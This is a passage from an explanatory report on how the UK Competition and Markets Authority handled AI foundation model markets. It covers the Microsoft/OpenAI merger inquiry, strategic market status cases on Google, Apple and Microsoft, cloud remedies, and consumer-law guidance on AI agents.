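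The published decision describes evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and senior managers at the two companies were in regular contact. Microsoft's control of compute had limited OpenAI's ability to work with some companies that used other clouds. In 2023 OpenAI also discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and it did not go ahead. The decision omits many details for commercial reasons, so readers cannot tell how far Microsoft was responsible for that.

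During the review, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it. By September 2024, however, OpenAI was describing Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, and it gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used this leverage.

The CMA could act on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI only if Microsoft had gone from material influence to de facto control, because the deadline for reviewing the original acquisition of influence had passed. The CMA believed that Microsoft had acquired material influence with its first investment, in 2019, and Microsoft eventually agreed. The CMA had not investigated at the time because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, the CMA again decided not to investigate, since the new agreements did not seem to change the level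 of control.

Events in November 2023 suggested that it might have. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow, and within days OpenAI announced his return and a largely new board. The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December. It went on to consider three ways in which Microsoft might control OpenAI:

- **Investment and governance.** Microsoft had no right to appoint a director. It learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and although he might not have returned without its support, most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to leave. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive these events. In October 2024 OpenAI also raised billions of dollars from other investors.
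- **Compute.** Exclusivity gave Microsoft a means of putting pressure on OpenAI. But in January 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not take up a right of first refusal. OpenAI could also build capacity with others, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API.
- **Intellectual property.** Microsoft could influence how OpenAI sold its technology. However, OpenAI had also launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers and made a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have accepted.

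The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not set its policy. Because control had not changed, there was no merger to review. The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

The CMA based this conclusion on the partnership "in its current form", and gave particular weight to the new compute terms. It did not decide whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI before January 2025, so the answer might have been different a year earlier. The change was good for OpenAI's independence, but the CMA obtained no binding promise from the companies to keep to it.

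The CMA opened its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, after 15 months of preliminary work, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suggested government pressure on regulators to support economic growth had affected the outcome. In January the government had replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The suspicion is understandable, but the CMA's legal reasoning is plausible, and nothing in the decision shows that politics changed the result.

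### Were the deals harmless?

The five reviews may suggest that the CMA exaggerated its warning, since it looked closely at some of the most prominent deals it had mapped and could not show that any was harmful. Alternatively, the deals may have escaped intervention because merger law was not designed for them.

The first interpretation fits Mistral and Inflection well. Microsoft had little influence over Mistral, and Inflection was a weak competitor. The Google case also gives this interpretation some support, although a finding of no material influence is not a full assessment of the effects on competition. The CMA completed such an assessment for only one of the five deals, Inflection.

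The second interpretation is more convincing for Amazon and OpenAI. Amazon's deal fell outside the rules because Anthropic's UK sales were small, but sales are a poor measure of how important its models are. Microsoft's deal fell outside because the CMA had not acted in 2019, when few people could have known what OpenAI would become. Cardell described a similar problem in her speech, where authorities recognise a technology company's importance too late. Even so, this gap in the law is not evidence that the deals caused harm, and the CMA can still investigate an exclusive contract or an abuse of dominance under the Competition Act 1998.

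### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The DMCC Act raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million from 1 January 2025, which on its own makes it harder to review deals with young companies. But it also added a test for deals between firms that do not compete. One firm must have at least 33% of the supply of some product or service in the UK and UK turnover above £350 million, while the other needs only a sufficient link to the UK. Amazon might have met this test through its cloud business, whatever Anthropic's sales. The CMA would still have had to show that Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

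The new test would not have solved the problem in the OpenAI case, which was about control and timing. The government has since focused on making the rules more predictable. In March 2025 it promised to consult on clearer versions of the material influence and share of supply tests, and it published proposals in January 2026. Clearer tests would address the complaint that investors cannot tell which deals the CMA will examine. But the CMA could treat the Inflection hiring as a merger because the law was flexible, and a narrower definition could make it easier to design deals that avoid review.

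The partnerships have also changed. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The following month Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, in which Amazon and Google had already invested. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

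OpenAI and Anthropic now depend less on any single backer, which makes it harder to argue that one firm controls either of them. But the leading developers also have financial ties to more of the large firms they might otherwise challenge. Merger control is poorly suited to this problem because regulators assess one deal at a time.

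## Later action on cloud, search, mobile, business software and AI agents

The review's published timetable ends on 16 April 2024, the day the CMA released the technical report. It then moved the work into its general monitoring of AI markets and said it might publish further updates "from time to time".

It had promised more than that. In the update paper five days earlier, the CMA had announced a dedicated programme for the rest of 2024, with four publications:

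- a paper on AI chips and their role in the value chain
- a joint statement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, on how competition, consumer and data protection law interact
- research on how consumers understand and use AI services, shared with the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators
- a further update in autumn 2024

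In December 2025 the review's web page still listed none of the four. The CMA may have published some elsewhere, most plausibly the shared research, so their absence from the page does not prove that it dropped them all. The chip paper would have filled a gap the CMA had left in the review from the start, and the autumn update was the obvious place to report whether firms were following the principles.

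### The change in political direction

In May 2025, four months after replacing the CMA's chair, the government issued a new "strategic steer", a non-binding statement of what it wants from the CMA. It asked the CMA to support growth and investment, to act quickly and predictably, and to consider whether authorities abroad were already dealing with a problem.

Ministers argued that unpredictable regulation was putting investors off. Cardell promised faster and more proportionate work, and maintained that competition helps the economy grow. Critics feared that large technology firms would use the growth agenda to escape scrutiny.

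Each side can cite some of the CMA's actions since then. Five months after the steer, the CMA used its new digital powers against Google and Apple, and in 2026 it acted against Microsoft. But it has accepted voluntary changes in place of binding rules, and in March 2026 it declined to open two cases that its cloud investigation had recommended.

### How strategic market status works

Strategic market status (SMS) is the CMA's main legal means of turning its concerns about large firms into binding rules. An SMS investigation normally takes up to nine months. The CMA defines a digital activity, such as general search, and collects evidence from the firm, its rivals and its customers. It then publishes a proposed decision, invites comments, hears the firm's arguments and decides. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) sets out these stages in its timetable.

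To designate a firm, the CMA must establish four things:

1. The digital activity has a link to the UK.
2. The firm's turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.
3. The firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, on an assessment that looks at least five years ahead.
4. The firm has a position of strategic significance, for example because of its size or because many other businesses rely on it.

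The five-year assessment requires the CMA to make the kind of forecast it avoided in 2023. It could not designate Google if it expected AI to end Google's dominance of search within those five years.

Once the CMA has designated a firm, it can impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules on the firm's behaviour in the designated activity. Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing and does not by itself change how the firm treats its rivals. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) explains the process for imposing requirements. Each requirement must serve one of three objectives: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA does not need evidence that the firm has already caused harm, but it must consider whether the rule would be effective and proportionate and how it would benefit consumers, and then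 consult the public.

The CMA can also make a "pro-competition intervention" to fix a competition problem in the market, but only after a further investigation. It can instead hold off if the firm offers voluntary changes that would help customers sooner.

The three objectives closely resemble the review's principles of fair dealing, choice and transparency. But the government introduced the bill in April 2023, shortly before the review began, so the bill that became the DMCC Act cannot have been based on the principles. More likely, both drew on the CMA's earlier work on digital markets.

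In the update paper, the CMA had named four areas where it might use these powers. All four had attracted regulators' attention for other reasons.

| Area named in April 2024 | Where the concern had already come up | SMS position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | A study of cloud services by the communications regulator, Ofcom, which began in 2022 | No investigation |
| Search | The CMA's study of online platforms and advertising, completed in 2020 | Google designated in October 2025 |
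| Mobile ecosystems | The CMA's study of Apple's and Google's mobile businesses, completed in 2022 | Apple and Google designated in October 2025 |
| Productivity software | Complaints about Microsoft's licensing, which the cloud investigation examined | Designation of Microsoft proposed in October 2026 |

The CMA would therefore probably have looked at most of these markets without the review, but the review may have influenced how much attention the CMA paid to AI in them.

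### Cloud services

Ofcom referred the cloud market to the CMA in October 2023. An independent group of panel members investigated the market and considered, among other things, how foundation models might affect competition between cloud providers. The main problems the group identified in its final decision in July 2025 were not specific to AI.

One problem was the difficulty of leaving a cloud provider. Customers paid "egress fees" to move their data out, and technical differences made it hard to use two clouds together. The other was Microsoft's licensing. Microsoft sets the licence terms for running Windows Server on Amazon's or Google's cloud, and it also sells a competing cloud, Azure.

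In its provisional decision, the group asked whether Microsoft could use its licensing to weaken rival clouds, whether it had an incentive to do so, and whether the licensing had harmed competition (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The group answered yes to all three questions, and it again found harm in its final decision. The CMA used the same reasoning about ability and incentive in its 2024 warning about AI, but here it also had evidence of an effect.

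The group recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but the CMA's board decided against this on 31 March 2026. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) called the decision a surprise and expected it to prompt questions about whether the CMA was under-using its new powers.

Instead, Microsoft and Amazon announced changes to their egress fees and to how well their services work with other clouds. The CMA said these changes would make it cheaper and easier to use more than one cloud, but that more was needed, and that its board would review progress after six months. In October it still thought the companies could do more, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it asked for evidence on two technical matters that can affect switching: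 the systems that control who can log in to a cloud service, and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running applications across many computers.

These measures fit the choice principle, since they help customers switch or combine providers, but they do much less for access. An AI developer may find it cheaper to move its data to another cloud, but the package does not oblige a provider to sell scarce computing capacity to a developer that competes with its own models. The CMA's later digital markets work has addressed access to compute less than any other main concern in the 2023 report.

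### Search

The CMA (2025) said when it proposed the designation that Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, and that over 200,000 UK firms spent more than £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year.

The CMA's search designation covers AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above Google's results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep this under review. One reason to treat assistants differently is that people use them for many tasks other than search, but people can also ask Gemini the same questions they ask AI Mode.

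In January 2026 the CMA proposed a conduct requirement that would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, and out of the training of Google's AI models beyond search, without disappearing from ordinary search results. This addresses the advantage in gathering web data that the CMA noted in 2023, since AI developers without a search engine cannot offer publishers visibility in return for their content. Of the six principles, the proposal is closest to fair dealing. It would not give other developers more data, but it could reduce Google's lead over them.

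The other proposal directly relevant to AI concerns choice screens, where people pick their default search service. Google would have to show one when a UK customer first uses an Android phone or opens Chrome, and again every year. In September 2026 the CMA proposed letting AI assistants appear as options. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that the CMA was still consulting on which assistants would qualify, and was considering conditions including technical and security requirements.

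A choice screen applies the choice principle directly, but its effect on competition is harder to predict because people tend to pick names they know. ChatGPT might gain many users from a choice screen, while a little-known new assistant might gain hardly any.

The proposal also strengthens the case for including Gemini, Google's own assistant, in the designation, because Cardell explained the change by saying that people are "increasingly using" AI assistants as their search service. Google could argue from the same trend that ChatGPT and its competitors now seriously threaten its search engine, and that its market power is less entrenched than the CMA believes.

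### Mobile platforms

The CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which include their operating systems, app stores and browsers. These platforms matter for AI because the owner of a phone's operating system can preinstall its own assistant and decide what other assistants can do. However good its model is, an independent assistant is at a disadvantage if it cannot read the calendar or respond to a button on the phone.

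So far the CMA has relied partly on voluntary action. In February 2026 Apple and Google offered commitments on how they review and rank apps, and Apple also offered a process for developers to request access to features of its operating system. An AI company could use that process, though Apple could still refuse. The commitments resemble the principles of fair dealing and choice, but they are not conduct requirements. If a company breaks them, the CMA would have to impose a binding rule before it could take enforcement action.

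### Microsoft's business software

The CMA (2026) opened its fourth SMS investigation, into Microsoft, on 14 May 2026. The earlier three were the search and mobile cases (The Next Web, *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*, 2026). The new one covers productivity suites, personal computer and server operating systems, databases and security software. The CMA is considering whether to treat them as a single activity, because organisations combine them to run a workplace. Between 20 and 30 million people in UK organisations use Microsoft's productivity software.

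The CMA included Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the investigation without making it a sixth category. The investigation covered the Copilot features inside programs such as Word and Outlook and the assistant functions of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The CMA also planned to examine how far Microsoft's other AI products belonged in the investigation.

Suppose a company already pays for Microsoft 365, with some Copilot features included, and a start-up offers it a better assistant. The company would have to pay extra, the assistant would need access to emails and documents in Microsoft's systems, and staff would have to find it while Copilot is already in the toolbar. The CMA has listed possible measures for each of these obstacles. It could make sure customers can buy products separately without a commercial penalty, require Microsoft to give competitors' products fair access to its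 technical interfaces, or set rules on defaults and prompts. The CMA also accepts that bundles can be cheaper and more convenient, and that close integration can improve security.

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. In *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, Woollacott (2026) reported that the proposal covers all five kinds of software and that the CMA attributes Microsoft's strength to the barriers customers face when switching. The CMA is still investigating whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

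Microsoft disputes the case, arguing in its response to the opening document that it faces substantial competition in all five areas, including from Google Workspace, and that customers differ too much in what they buy to justify a single designation. After the October proposal, a spokesperson told Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable". That addresses only part of the concern, because a customer who has already paid for Copilot in a bundle has less reason to buy another assistant, even if Copilot works well alongside it.

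Outside opinion is also divided. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, objected in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that the scope was too broad and that Copilot lacks substantial market power. Copilot may well lack that power on its own, but the CMA is worried that Microsoft could use its power in Office and Windows to help Copilot, which does not require Copilot to be dominant already. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) supported the investigation and complained that Microsoft steers customers towards its own AI. As a competitor, it stands to gain from restrictions on Microsoft, so the CMA will need evidence of what customers do.

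The case also revives part of the cloud investigation. If the CMA designates Microsoft, it could require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory prices for Microsoft's software whichever cloud a customer uses, and restrict licensing terms that favour Azure.

Any such rules would resemble the principles of fair dealing and choice. The CMA said that its choice of issues was informed by conversations with stakeholders, its scanning of the market, the cloud investigation and action in other countries, but it did not list the foundation models review. Still, its description of AI features that become more valuable as they learn from their users is similar to the feedback loop in its 2024 warning.

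The CMA published responses to its proposal on 2 December 2026 and must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

### Consumer law and AI agents

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide whether a business has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court. These powers apply whether or not the business has strategic market status or any market power.

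The CMA said in the update paper that it would consider guidance on consumer law in AI markets if businesses needed it. In 2026 it published guidance on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for people with limited supervision. This may be the clearest case of the CMA acting on a suggestion from the review, although the spread of agents would have been reason enough to publish the guidance. The guidance explains how existing law applies when a business uses an agent, and creates no new duties.

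*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) describes an investigation the CMA opened in July 2026 into how Microsoft told consumers about changes to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions, including the addition of Copilot. The case is separate from the SMS investigation, which covers organisations, not households. It concerns whether Microsoft gave people proper information, not whether it has too much power. The CMA has not announced a finding. Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, also wrote that businesses deploying AI must be "responsible and accountable to consumers". This resembles the accountability principle, but the duty she was describing comes from consumer law.

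The CMA took a different approach with Meta, which told it in advance about plans to launch a personal AI agent called Muse in the UK. They discussed the plans for several weeks before the launch on 24 November 2026. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said Meta had changed its terms and conditions after these discussions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say which terms had changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much consumers gained.

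The CMA expects suppliers of agents to explain the risks when people sign up, and to tell them what may happen if they give an agent more access to their information or more freedom to act. People should be able to control the agent easily. The terms should match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

These demands are close to the transparency and accountability principles, but they go further in one respect. The 2024 principles dealt mostly with systems that give people information, where a user can check an answer before relying on it. An agent may already have bought something or sent a message by the time its user notices a mistake, so people need to be able to limit what it does as well as know that they are dealing with AI. The CMA based these demands on consumer law and did not invoke its six principles.

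Some of the risks fall outside consumer law, because an agent may handle personal data or make payments. On 16 November, the DRCF's members wrote jointly to ministers about personal agents. The CMA has said it will watch how Muse works in practice and act if it has concerns.
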